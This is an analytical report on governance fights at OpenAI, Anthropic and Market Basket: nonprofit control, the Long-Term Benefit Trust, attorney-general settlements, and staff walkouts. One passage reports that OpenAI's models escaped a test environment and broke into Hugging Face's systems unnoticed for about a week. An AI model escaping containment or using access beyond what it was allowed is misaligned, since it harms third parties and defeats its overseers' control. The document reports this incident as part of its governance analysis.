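These signatures worked differently from those on the 2023 staff letter. Former employees had no jobs to quit, so more signatures would not have made OpenAI harder to run. Their letters could succeed only by persuading officials with the power to act, and the quality of the argument probably mattered more for that than the number of signatures.

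### Why the attorneys general could wait

OpenAI is a Delaware nonprofit, and under Delaware law the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". California's attorney general supervises charities that do business or hold assets in the state, including those incorporated elsewhere. Either official could have sued to block the conversion, or to undo it after investors had bought their shares. Sensible investors would not want to take that risk, so OpenAI needed both officials to say they did not object.

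Attorneys general Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California could each go to court without anyone else's support, so they were not playing a coordination game. If they heard that the conversion was certain, they learned only that they might soon have to act. In Granovetter's terms, each had a threshold of zero or one that was unreachable, depending on their view of the law, and the number of supporters could not change it.

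They also had time. Jennings opened her review on October 9, 2024, in response to news reports, eleven weeks before OpenAI published its plan, and finished it more than a year later. The SoftBank deadline did not bind her, and as it approached, OpenAI had more to gain by agreeing to her conditions.

The two officials could still be pressured, because both states want to keep large companies. The first commitment in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI is that the company will keep its headquarters in the state, and the preamble emphasizes jobs and tax revenue. A threat to move elsewhere might have influenced Bonta more than any claim that the conversion was inevitable.

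### What OpenAI conceded in May 2025

On May 5 OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. Bret Taylor, the board's chair, attributed the decision to "hearing from civic leaders" and to talks with the two attorneys general, Jennings and Bonta. The Delaware Department of Justice later gave the attorneys general more of the credit, writing that the change followed their "engagement and prompting".

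OpenAI kept most of the rest of its plan. The business would still become a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares and remove the caps on investors' returns. Altman told employees that the caps had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies".

It was also unclear how much "control" would mean. In a letter a week later, Not For Private Gain pointed out that the new corporation's directors would have no overriding duty to the mission unless its charter gave them one. On May 15, ten days after its concession, OpenAI was still disputing the critics' case, telling Bonta in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the April petition advanced "serious misconceptions" about the company.

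### The October 2025 settlement

Bonta's office and OpenAI signed their memorandum on October 27, 2025. Jennings issued a formal statement of no objection the next day, and OpenAI completed the restructuring. Taylor wrote that the company had made several changes because of the discussions and was better for them.

According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 percent of the new corporation, OpenAI Group. Microsoft held about 27 percent, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47 percent. The foundation also has a warrant that gives it the right to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

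The table, based mainly on Not For Private Gain's comparison, shows how far the outcome moved back from the original plan.

| | Structure from 2019 | Plan of December 2024 | Outcome in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control | It controlled the management of the business | None beyond a minority shareholder's votes | It appoints and can remove directors, and must approve safety decisions |
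| Does the mission come before profit? | Yes | No | Only on safety and security |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2%, plus all profits above the caps | About $30 billion | 26%, or about $130 billion, plus the warrant |
| Nonprofit's authority over AGI | OpenAI reserved AGI for it to govern | None | None beyond the powers above |

The foundation controls OpenAI Group through a special class of shares, Class N. While the foundation holds these shares, only its board can appoint OpenAI Group's directors, and it can also remove them. OpenAI Group needs the foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell itself or create other shares that carry votes on directors. Only the foundation's board can decide to give up the Class N shares.

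Shareholders have a narrower power. They can remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but shareholders other than the foundation may not remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If the two-thirds applies to all shares, removing a director whom the foundation supported would require the votes of 90 percent of the stock outside the foundation. That would have to include Microsoft's shares, because the remaining shareholders hold only 47 percent of the company.

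OpenAI Group's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when deciding safety and security issues. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the committee, sits only on the foundation's board and observes the corporation's meetings without a vote.

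OpenAI also gave the states continuing rights. It must give Bonta's office 21 days' notice before the foundation agrees to a change of control, a new mission for the corporation or weaker Class N rights, and it must pay for the experts he hires to review the change. A San Francisco court settles disputes, and neither party can end the agreement without the other's consent. OpenAI must also give Jennings advance notice of significant changes in governance. Notice doesn't let the officials veto a change, but it gives them three weeks to decide whether to sue.

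### Was control preserved or hollowed out?

Supporters of the settlement treated the nonprofit's formal powers as real control. Senator Chris Coons of Delaware said that the settlement ensured a nonprofit "remains in control of OpenAI" (Office of Senator Chris Coons, *Senator Coons statement on Delaware agreement with OpenAI*, 2025). Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that this control "is illusory" because the nonprofit had never imposed its values on the business.

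Weissman's reason is not quite right, since the nonprofit's board did try in November 2023, but its failure supports his conclusion.

The overlap between the two boards is a stronger objection. When the restructuring closed, seven of the foundation's eight directors, all but Kolter, also sat on OpenAI Group's board. Because the foundation appoints the corporation's directors, they were mostly appointing themselves. Not For Private Gain argues that if such directors feel loyal mainly to the corporation, the foundation's powers chiefly protect them against large shareholders such as Microsoft. OpenAI says the overlap avoids "fragmented governance". It did not answer a reporter's questions about how it would keep the foundation independent, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025).

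Evidence from Musk's trial suggests that dismissing Altman has also become harder. *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026), in the trade newsletter Shopifreaks, summarizes an analysis by David Schizer, a Columbia law professor and expert witness for Musk. Under bylaws adopted in October 2025, two-thirds of the corporation's non-employee directors must vote to dismiss the chief executive. Previously a simple majority of the nonprofit's board was enough.

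At first this made little difference, because two-thirds of the six non-employees was four votes, the same as a majority of all seven directors. OpenAI added two outside directors in July 2026. If nobody has left, six of the eight non-employees must now agree, while a majority of the full board would be five. The foundation could get around the rule by replacing directors who refused, but the extra step would give Altman's supporters time to organize.

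Kolter testified in May 2026 that the safety committee had formally requested delays to models twice, that it had caused other delays by asking for more information, and that nobody had pushed back. His testimony is the best evidence that some control survived, though he did not say publicly which models the committee delayed or why. Taylor described the arrangement differently at the same trial, calling the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and saying the corporation was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

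A harder test came that summer, when OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI took about a week to realize its own models were responsible. Not For Private Gain (2026) notes that OpenAI has not disclosed what the committee knew beforehand, and finds no public sign that the committee has its own staff for overseeing the corporation. The foundation also had no chief executive. The agreements required a second director, in addition to Kolter, to sit only on the foundation's board by late October 2026, but OpenAI had not yet named one in September.

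Not For Private Gain opposed the restructuring, but its review judges or presumes OpenAI compliant on most of the points it checks. On the evidence so far, the settlement preserved a real power to delay models but did much less to create a board that would defy the company's management.

### The end of Musk v. Altman

Musk argued that Altman and Brockman had persuaded him to fund a charity and then turned it into a business for private gain. In March 2025 the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, refused to halt the conversion while the case continued, but offered an early trial. The trial took place in the spring of 2026, six months after the restructuring. Tabios (2026), in *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, put Musk's claim at $150 billion. OpenAI said he had given less than a third of the $137 million it raised in cash donations, which would make his claim more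 than 3,000 times his gift. He argued that the defendants should surrender what they had gained rather than refund his donations.

The jury found on May 18 that Musk had sued too late, so the court never decided whether the conversion had betrayed the charity. Appeals often take more than a year, so the verdict was likely to stand through the end of 2026 even if Musk appealed. The agreements with Delaware and California therefore remain the main legal limits on what OpenAI can do with its structure.

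### Who believed that the outcome was settled?

The plan's apparent inevitability influenced investors most, but even they hedged. SoftBank committed to invest while both states were still reviewing the plan, but kept the right to halve the round. OpenAI restructured two months before the deadline, with the nonprofit still appointing the directors, and SoftBank still completed its investment in December 2025. This casts doubt on the claim that investors could not accept an unusual structure. They evidently wanted ordinary shares without a cap and cared less about who chose the board.

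Microsoft bargained instead of hurrying to join the winning side. According to Fortune (2025), it gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing. In return, OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, and Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's research methods until 2030 or until AGI is verified, whichever comes first.

OpenAI's staff did not publicly revolt against the plan. They may have thought resistance was hopeless, but they also had a financial reason to accept the plan, because uncapped shares were worth more to them. The people who objected most openly had already left.

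The attorneys general did not accept that the nonprofit had to give up control. It is harder to judge whether they accepted the rest of the plan as inevitable. Both negotiated the terms of a conversion instead of trying to prevent one, and neither preserved the profit caps. They may have concluded on the merits that OpenAI needed the capital. But if the announcement and the deadline led them to consider how OpenAI should convert instead of whether it should, much of the dispute had been settled in OpenAI's favor before the negotiations began.

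There is little evidence that OpenAI deliberately tried to make its plan seem inevitable. Companies that announce a plan usually hope others will adjust to it, and the deadlines also protected investors who wanted ordinary shares. OpenAI's directors could not make the plan succeed just by getting enough people to expect it, because two of the people whose cooperation they needed had no reason to follow the rest.

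### The share listing

The next outcome OpenAI announced, a public listing of its shares, has also been delayed. On June 8, 2026, OpenAI said it had confidentially filed for the listing. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Confidential IPO Filing Joins Race for Largest Public Listing Ever* (2026), it disclosed the filing because it expected the news to leak. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Files Confidential SEC Paperwork for IPO* (2026) notes that Anthropic had announced its own move toward a listing a week earlier.

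In September 2026 Altman ruled out taking OpenAI public that year, citing the work still to do on safety and alignment (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). Weak demand may have been another reason. That month OpenAI sought $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion or more, but investors showed less interest than it expected. By December 1 it was trying to raise up to $20 billion privately at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (EconoTimes, 2026, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*).

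A listing would probably dilute the foundation's stake. If it fell from 26 to 20 percent, the other shareholders could remove a director with 83 percent of their shares instead of 90 percent. Dilution alone would not end the foundation's right to appoint directors, because that right depends on the Class N shares, not the size of the stake. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that this right and the safety committee's powers will survive a listing. The foundation would have to consent to any listing terms that weakened the Class N rights, and Bonta's office would have to receive notice of those terms at least 21 days before the foundation consented.

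## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust: a control structure not yet tested in a fight

Anthropic went public before OpenAI. On November 19, 2026, it began selling more than $81 billion of shares at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, called it the largest initial public offering ever. The buyers got no say over most of the board, because the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of up to five people with no financial stake in the company, elects four of its seven directors. If those four agreed, they could dismiss the chief executive, as OpenAI's board did in 2023. They have never tried, so for now documents are the only evidence of the trust's strength.

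### The trustees and their one share

In October 2026, the trust had one empty seat and four members, who are listed in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The others are Richard Fontaine, head of a national security think tank; Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist; and Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman, who shared a Nobel Prize with Diamond and Dybvig for research on banks and financial crises. Bernanke joined in June and Stubbs in October. Only Shah remains of the five original trustees from 2023.

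The trustees choose their own successors. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that they appoint new members by majority vote to one-year terms, which they can renew without limit. They must first notify the board's nominating and governance committee. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the sister of its chief executive, Dario Amodei, sits on that committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. Management therefore learns about a new trustee in advance, but the notice requirement does not let it block the appointment. When Anthropic announced an earlier appointment, it wrote that trustees chose new members "in consultation with Anthropic".

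The founders also helped select the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, who directs a program on AI and law at the University of Texas, said in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) that this could either help preserve the mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence. He called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

The trust's power comes from a single Class T share, one of five classes of stock.

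| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other ordinary shareholders | 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T (one share) | The trust | Elects and removes four directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
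| N | Amazon, Google and other business partners | None, unless the law requires one | Yes |

The general vote elects the other three directors, so the founders control those seats as long as they agree among themselves. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, and its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on November 17, summarize the trust's rights in the same words. The one small change to the governance summary is that Anthropic would create the employee class just before the sale closed instead of on completion.

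According to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026), Anthropic expressly denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. They can advise and choose directors, but they cannot on their own stop the release of a dangerous model. Frazier said he had seen no explicit rule that the board must make that decision.

In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, first published in 2023, Anthropic also promised to notify the trust of certain actions that could significantly alter the business. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, says the trust can also block major decisions. The trust probably can, but mainly through the directors it elects.

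Anthropic originally promised that the trust would elect a growing number of directors and reach a majority within four years. It has kept that promise, and the trust has had the right to elect four directors since February 2026. The bigger change is that the founders now have a special share and employees have their own voting class, neither of which existed in 2023.

### Who can overrule it

Anthropic's 2023 description of the trust included "failsafe" provisions under which large enough majorities of stockholders could change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. The required majorities would rise as the trust gained power. Anthropic reasoned that nobody had tried such a design before and that it might need repair.

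Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, a reference page with automated fact-checks, says that until November 2025 one threshold was 75 percent of the voting power, excluding nonvoting preferred stock and the trust's own share. Majorities of the founders' and preferred stock provided an alternative route.

The charter has changed since then. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) examined the version in force in early October 2026 and found no clause that let other shareholders override the trust. Converting the trust's share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent. The writer concluded that any override must be in the trust agreement, which is not public.

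Anthropic then adopted another charter for the share sale. Mowshowitz reads the October filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust, though his summary doesn't specify the majority they would need. His reading fits other accounts of the employee shares. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported in September that these shares would carry tie-breaking votes on some corporate issues, and Popular AI describes them as carrying votes on specified protections.

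The old 75 percent threshold may no longer apply, but it gives a sense of scale. If an override required 75 percent of today's general vote, the founders would start with 50.1 percent and need another 24.9 points, about half of the 49.9 points carried by Class A shares. The founders own some of those shares. Amazon and Google could not help, because their shares don't vote.

The founders' share has limits too. If most founders cannot agree on how to vote it, its votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. It disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders remain in their holding company for 90 days. After that, the board divides into three groups serving three-year terms, which makes it harder to replace many directors at once. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on. Anthropic has also planned for the possibility that the Class T share passes to someone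 with no commitment to the mission. The directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose.

### The designers' case and the critics'

*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), by John Morley and two other lawyers who worked on the design, presents the trust as an addition to the public benefit corporation. In that legal form, shareholders elect the directors and can replace one for taking the public purpose too seriously. The trust instead lets people who gain nothing from a higher share price elect most of the directors. Anthropic wrote that it wanted directors to have "the requisite accountability and incentives" when their decisions would matter far beyond the company.

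The best-known criticism, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, argues that stockholders can apparently "overrule, modify, or abrogate" the trust, on terms that Anthropic had not published. Anthropic had therefore not shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. Some readers worried about Amazon and Google, whose large stakes might make it easy for mainly profit-driven investors to reach a supermajority.

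The share sale has largely resolved the worry about Amazon and Google. But if Mowshowitz is right, the founders and staff are now the ones who can overrule the trust, and they are the same kind of coalition that defeated OpenAI's board. Founders and staff may generally care more about the mission than investors do, as the trust's designers might argue, but that may not help in a dispute over a founder's job.

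A trust can also be weak because its seats are empty. According to loops, in early October 2026 Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan held three of the trust's four board seats, and the fourth was empty. The other three directors, Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi, had been elected by preferred shareholders. The trust therefore lacked the majority it was entitled to, and under the charter then in force, the chief executive broke ties. If a vote to dismiss Dario Amodei had tied, he would have decided it himself unless another rule made him stand aside. Delay in filling the fourth seat could therefore have been enough to protect him, without anyone overruling the trustees. It is unclear whether the new charter kept the tie-break.

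Anthropic says it wants trustees with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. None of the four trustees in October 2026 had made a career in AI safety research, and Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety. Such trustees may be good at spotting a dishonest executive, but they would find it harder to tell the staff, on their own authority, that a model was too dangerous to release.

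### If the trust's directors dismissed the chief executive

Suppose all seven board seats are full, and the four directors appointed by the trust vote to dismiss Dario Amodei while the other three vote against. The table lists whose cooperation the four would need to dismiss him and to deal with what follows.

| Step | Who has to cooperate |
|---|---|
| Dismiss him and appoint an interim chief executive | All four trust-elected directors |
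| Remove him from the board too | The founders, whose share elects him |
| Replace a trust-elected director who changes sides | The trustees, and someone else's approval for one of the four seats |
| Keep training and running models | Staff and suppliers of computing power |
| Pay the next year's computing bills | Nobody new, since the cash is in hand |
| Raise money after that | Investors, lenders and customers |
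| Keep the trust's powers | Enough founders or employees who refuse to overrule it |

The four votes are just enough to dismiss Amodei, so if one of those directors changed sides over the weekend, the board could vote four to three to bring him back. OpenAI's board lost one of its four votes when Sutskever changed sides. Anthropic's trustees could replace a wavering director, while OpenAI had nobody above its board who could do that. The trustees could also lose their nerve and replace the directors who had voted for the dismissal.

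Amodei would remain a director, so he could attend board meetings, which his sister chairs. Altman and Brockman, by contrast, had to ask allies what OpenAI's board was thinking.

The founders would then have to decide what to do with their share. If at least four of them backed Amodei, they could ask employees to join them in overruling the trust. OpenAI's staff could only threaten to resign, but Anthropic's might be able to win by voting. Voting is a much smaller sacrifice, so many would have low thresholds, in Granovetter's terms. Whether they followed one another would depend partly on how the company counted the votes. A public list would put pressure on the last few holdouts, as the OpenAI letter did, while a confidential count would not.

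If the founders split three against three with one undecided, their share of the vote would follow the Class A votes, and ordinary shareholders would decide any general vote. Predictions of who would win would then have a much larger audience. Mass resignation would be risky for the founders. If leaving Anthropic also meant leaving their holding company, five departures would end the founders' voting majority after 90 days and strengthen the trust they were fighting.

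Researchers and engineers could walk out without a vote, and nothing in the charter can stop them. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* made this point about staff and suppliers before the share sale, and it still holds. The trustees would need an interim chief executive whom the staff would work for, and reasons they could give on the first evening.

Suppliers have less formal power than their stakes suggest. Amazon owned 14.6 percent of Anthropic after the sale and Google 13.4 percent, but neither can vote on directors. Suppliers do have contracts with Anthropic. Google had offered another $10 billion of financing, subject to conditions, and AMD had agreed to buy up to $2.5 billion more stock as Anthropic deployed AMD's chips. Other contracts govern what happens if Anthropic does not pay its rent. Zinner points out that having such rights does not show that a supplier has used them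 to apply pressure. A supplier that cut off a paying customer would also lose a lot of business.

The new management could pay Anthropic's bills for a year without raising money from investors, provided that customers did not leave in large numbers. Anthropic's compute commitments totaled $895.4 billion in the amended filing described in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). But only about $70.7 billion of its contractual commitments fell due in the twelve months after September 30, and Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from the share sale. After the first year, the new management would need steady revenue and probably new capital.

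On paper, the trust is better protected against investors than OpenAI's board was in 2023, but no better protected against a united staff. If employees can vote to overrule the trust, it may be more vulnerable to them than the board was.

### A share price as a running forecast

During a dispute, Anthropic's share price would work as a forecast that everyone saw at the same time. Its employees could hardly avoid watching the price, whereas probably few OpenAI employees watched Polymarket's small contract on Altman's return.

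If q is the chance that the chief executive returns, the price should be roughly

price = q × (value if he returns) + (1 − q) × (value if he does not)

Suppose investors think a share is worth $90 if Amodei returns and $60 if he doesn't. A price of $66 then implies a 20 percent chance of his return, and a price of $81 implies 70 percent. An employee could follow these odds by the minute. If she owned 20,000 shares, a fall from $90 to $66 would also cost her $480,000 on paper.

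Staff would thus see the share price as news about who was winning, and it would also give them a reason to want one side to win. In 2023 Thrive could put pressure on OpenAI's staff by suspending a single purchase of their shares. No investor could do that to staff who can sell on a stock exchange, but a falling price might worry them just as much.

A share price is harder to interpret than a betting contract because nobody announces the two values in the formula. A fall to $66 could mean that investors expect Amodei to lose, or that they think the fight has damaged the company whoever wins. A steady price could help the board. If the shares opened on Monday near Friday's close, fewer people would believe claims that the company was about to collapse. The effect therefore depends on what investors think of the chief executive, and they may like him for reasons largely unrelated to safety.

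Moving the share price to make one side look like the winner would be extremely expensive in a company worth $1.5 trillion. Spreading rumors would cost less, but it carries more legal risk once shares trade publicly. Someone who invented a story about an agreement in principle could face a fraud case, and insiders who knew the truth could not lawfully trade on it. Exchanges also close at the weekend, so a share price would have covered little more than two trading days of the OpenAI dispute, which ran from a Friday afternoon to a Tuesday night.

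### The MisAnthropic Statement

On November 18, 2026, the day before the shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research and advocacy group, released a public statement against Anthropic. The signatures were a form of pressure from people who had no vote at the company and no jobs there to give up.

*The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that it could concentrate power and escape human control. It also accuses the company of using its reputation for safety to attract investors, employees and the public while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and lobbied for regulation that served its own interests. It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and calls on readers to reject its attempt to amass power. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the organizers cite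 Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its commitments to pause unilaterally.

By November 24 the organizers counted more than 1,000 signatories. That number is harder to interpret than the count on OpenAI's staff letter, which could be compared with a workforce of 770. Here, almost anyone could sign after confirming an email address. The names probably mattered more than the total. They included Nobel laureates, the legal scholars Laurence Tribe and Lawrence Lessig, and a co-founder of Anthropic's competitor xAI. Nate Soares, who runs an institute that warns AI could cause human extinction, signed alongside Guillaume Verdon, who campaigns for faster AI development. The Center for AI Safety called the coalition "rare" in its press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026).

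The signatories were not trying to take over Anthropic. They asked for no board seats, proposed no new chief executive and made no prediction about who would end up in charge. Their signatures could work only by changing what investors, recruits, customers or officials thought of the company.

It is unclear whether Anthropic answered the statement directly. Its filings describe its legal form as consistent with a "commitment to artificial intelligence (“AI”) safety and responsibility". Mowshowitz interprets the filings to mean that Anthropic will not slow down alone, because most measures to pace AI development would have to cover the whole industry. This could serve as an answer to the charge of racing, though the signatories would probably not accept it.

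The statement did not visibly deter investors. On November 17, Anthropic expected to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. It sold roughly 975 million at $83, and the shares closed at $88.91 on November 20. But large funds would have placed most of their orders before the statement appeared, so the strong demand does not show that they read it and disagreed. Researchers deciding where to work had more time to consider it.

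## Staff walkouts with different results: Market Basket and Thinking Machines Lab

If Anthropic's board ever dismissed its chief executive, much would depend on whether the staff walked out, and nobody can test that in advance. Something unusually close to such a test has happened twice at Market Basket, a New England grocery chain whose board dismissed the same chief executive, Arthur T. Demoulas, in 2014 and again in 2025. Employees stopped work in 2014 until he came back, but they apparently kept working in 2025.

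*DSM HoldCo, Inc. v. Demoulas* (Laster, 2026) gives the fullest account of both disputes. J. Travis Laster, the Delaware judge who ruled on the second, heard from eleven witnesses, live or by deposition, but their testimony about 2014 concerned events more than ten years in the past.

### Six weeks in the summer of 2014

Market Basket now has about 90 stores, more than 30,000 employees and annual revenue of almost $8 billion. Demoulas became chief executive in 2008. Laster calls him "an excellent operator, but an imperious leader". In 2012, Demoulas told his directors that there was "only one boss in the company".

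Two branches of the Demoulas family held Market Basket's shares. In June 2014, a relative who had usually supported Arthur T. Demoulas sided with the other branch, led by his cousin Arthur S. Demoulas, and gave it a majority. That branch replaced two directors, and the new board dismissed Arthur T. for failing to give it information or meet its members. The board appointed two outsiders, Felicia Thornton and James Gooch, as co-chief executives.

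Hundreds of warehouse workers and drivers then refused to deliver fresh produce, according to Boston 25 News. Shelves emptied, and customers went elsewhere, some out of solidarity and others because they couldn't find fresh food. Many suppliers stopped filling orders. A director testified that most employees eventually joined the walkout. But a few hundred warehouse workers and drivers had been enough to cripple the stores. The customers who left because the shelves were bare would have done so whatever they thought of the family or of who would win.

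Demoulas has always denied any part in the walkout, but Laster did not believe him. Demoulas had asked his top lieutenant more than once whether store managers would lock the doors if the other side of the family fired him. *We Are Market Basket* (Ton, Kochan and Reavis, 2015), a business school case study, puts more weight on the loyalty of employees, who spent six weeks protesting alongside suppliers and customers. The two accounts are compatible, because managers can organize a walkout but can't easily keep one going for six weeks among people who don't care who runs the company.

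The company lost hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue over six weeks and came close to bankruptcy. In July Demoulas proposed that he and his three sisters buy out their cousins, and in August the cousins agreed to sell their 50.5 percent for $1.6 billion, which the buyers borrowed.

The walkout therefore got the majority owners to sell but did not change the board's mind. Each branch owned about half the company, so the losses hurt both about equally, but the cousins could stop losing money by selling for $1.6 billion.

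### What the board prepared in 2025

After the purchase, each sister owned 20.4 percent of the company and Demoulas owned 28.4 percent, with the rest in a trust for their children. The sisters felt he shut them out. Starting in 2019, they used their combined majority to replace his allies on the board, and by October 2023 three of the five directors were outsiders they had chosen: Steven Collins, an investor; Jay Hachigian, a corporate lawyer; and Michael Keyes, who worked in real estate.

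In August 2024 these three gave Demoulas a list of requests. They wanted budgets, approval of large building projects, presentations from other managers and a successor who was not one of his children. They also asked the company not to celebrate the tenth anniversary of the walkout. A publicity campaign about the anniversary went ahead five days later, and Demoulas did nothing to stop it. Hachigian thought it "dangerous to be reminding the public of a boycott". His worry makes sense if a walkout is a coordination game, because anniversary coverage reminds every employee at once of what their colleagues did the last time a board fired Demoulas, even though it contains no prediction.

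In April 2025 the directors heard from two people that Demoulas's lieutenants were telling store managers to be ready to "choose sides" if anything happened to him. The directors then learned that he had paid employees $15 million in bonuses, without telling the board, to thank them for 2014. The bonuses averaged less than $500 per employee, but the directors concluded that he was preparing for another fight.

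Hachigian and Collins had not checked the rumors, although one of their two informants, a recently retired executive, had told them in January that he did not expect a walkout or a boycott. He was apparently the lieutenant whom Demoulas had once asked about locking the doors, so he was in a good position to judge.

The directors prepared anyway. Hachigian had already asked Stephen Bebis, a friend of one of the sisters, whether he would serve as interim chief executive. The three hired a law firm and three public relations firms, and drafted suspension letters and press statements. They also formed a committee without Bill Shea, the last director on Demoulas's side, because they expected him to pass on what he heard.

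On May 28 Hachigian and Collins delivered the letters by hand. The committee had suspended Demoulas on full pay while the law firm investigated. It had also suspended his lieutenants, two of his children and his brother-in-law. The company put out a press release the same day, and all three directors spoke to reporters about "credible allegations" that he was organizing a walkout. His spokesperson called the investigation "a farcical cover for a hostile takeover", CBS News reported.

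### A summer without a walkout

Although the company had barred them, two of the suspended lieutenants visited more than 25 of its properties to press employees to back Demoulas, and they waved at the security cameras. The company eventually got a court order against them. A website run by Demoulas's publicist's firm posted contact details for the directors and sisters, who then received death threats.

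On August 1 the *Boston Globe* published "This is how the Market Basket family feud will end", an opinion article by David D'Alessandro, a former insurance executive. He called on customers to boycott the chain, and Demoulas's campaign repeated the call on social media.

Laster's opinion mentions no walkout in 2025. That is good evidence that no large one happened, because the directors were defending their fear of a walkout and would have had good reason to tell the judge about one. Several of the company's executives ran the business during the suspension. After the dismissal, the board made the chief financial officer interim chief executive, and Laster found that the company was "performing well".

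In a report released on September 2, the law firm found that Demoulas had "condoned, and more likely orchestrated" a plan for a walkout, a work slowdown and a boycott if the board dismissed him. Its investigators had interviewed 24 current and former employees, several of whom said his lieutenants had encouraged a walkout. But the firm was also advising the directors on their dispute with him, so it was not neutral.

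Mediation failed, and on September 9 the three directors, by then the whole board, dismissed Demoulas. They filed Market Basket's *Verified Complaint Pursuant to 8 Del. C. § 225(a)* (2025) at 10:37 that night, asking the court to confirm that the dismissal was valid. Demoulas replied that they had acted in bad faith to benefit his sisters.

Laster ruled for the directors on April 20, 2026. He applied the business judgment rule, under which Delaware courts leave a decision alone if independent directors made it in good faith, with reasonable care and for some rational purpose. Goodwin's *There’s Only One Boss* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that directors need not investigate every rumor exhaustively before acting. The ruling therefore establishes only that the directors could reasonably fear a walkout, not that one was coming. Laster wrote that "we will never know if another path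 might have been better".

Demoulas, who remains a large shareholder, did not appeal. His spokesperson told Boston 25 News that Delaware's courts were "not the right forum". *Market Basket Sets Grand Opening Date For Scarborough, Maine, Store* (Dionne, 2026) reported that the chain would open a store in Scarborough on November 6, 2026. The directors had complained, among other things, that they learned of the purchase of a site there only minutes before the public did.

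### Why the second dispute ended differently

| | 2014 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority owners | His cousins' branch, 50.5% | His three sisters, about 61% |
| Revenue lost | At least $33 million a week on average | No loss recorded |
| Replacement | Two outsiders | Existing executives, then the chief financial officer |
| Board's explanation | He withheld information and avoided the board | He was planning a walkout and resisted oversight |
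| His lieutenants | Two dismissed with him, the others still in their jobs | Suspended at the same time as him |
| Public forecasts of his return | None in Laster's account | None in Laster's account |
| Result | He bought out the majority with his sisters | The court upheld his dismissal |

Boards are often advised to have a successor ready and to give a reason, but neither explains why the two disputes ended differently. The 2014 board did both and still lost. But the successors it chose were strangers, and employees who refused to work for them could not be sure that anyone else in the company would agree to. In 2025 employees mostly kept taking orders from managers they already knew.

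Ownership probably mattered more. In 2014 Demoulas had his sisters on his side and needed to buy out only the cousins. By 2025 the sisters were the majority owners. Collins had valued the company at $4.8 billion or more the year before, which would make their shares worth roughly $2.9 billion before debt. To buy them out, Demoulas would have had to raise that money without their help, and they would have had to be willing to sell. A walkout might still have frightened them into reinstating him, but an employee giving up wages for him had less reason than in 2014 to think it would work.

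The suspensions may also have prevented a walkout by removing the people most likely to start one. If so, the directors' fear was what Merton called a suicidal prophecy, a prediction that prevents what it predicts. But the stores would also have stayed open if the rumors had been groundless, so the quiet summer doesn't prove the directors right. Demoulas's lieutenants had likely planned something, given the interviews and the fact that Laster didn't believe Demoulas's denials. It is much less certain that the staff would have followed them, and the retired executive had thought they wouldn't.

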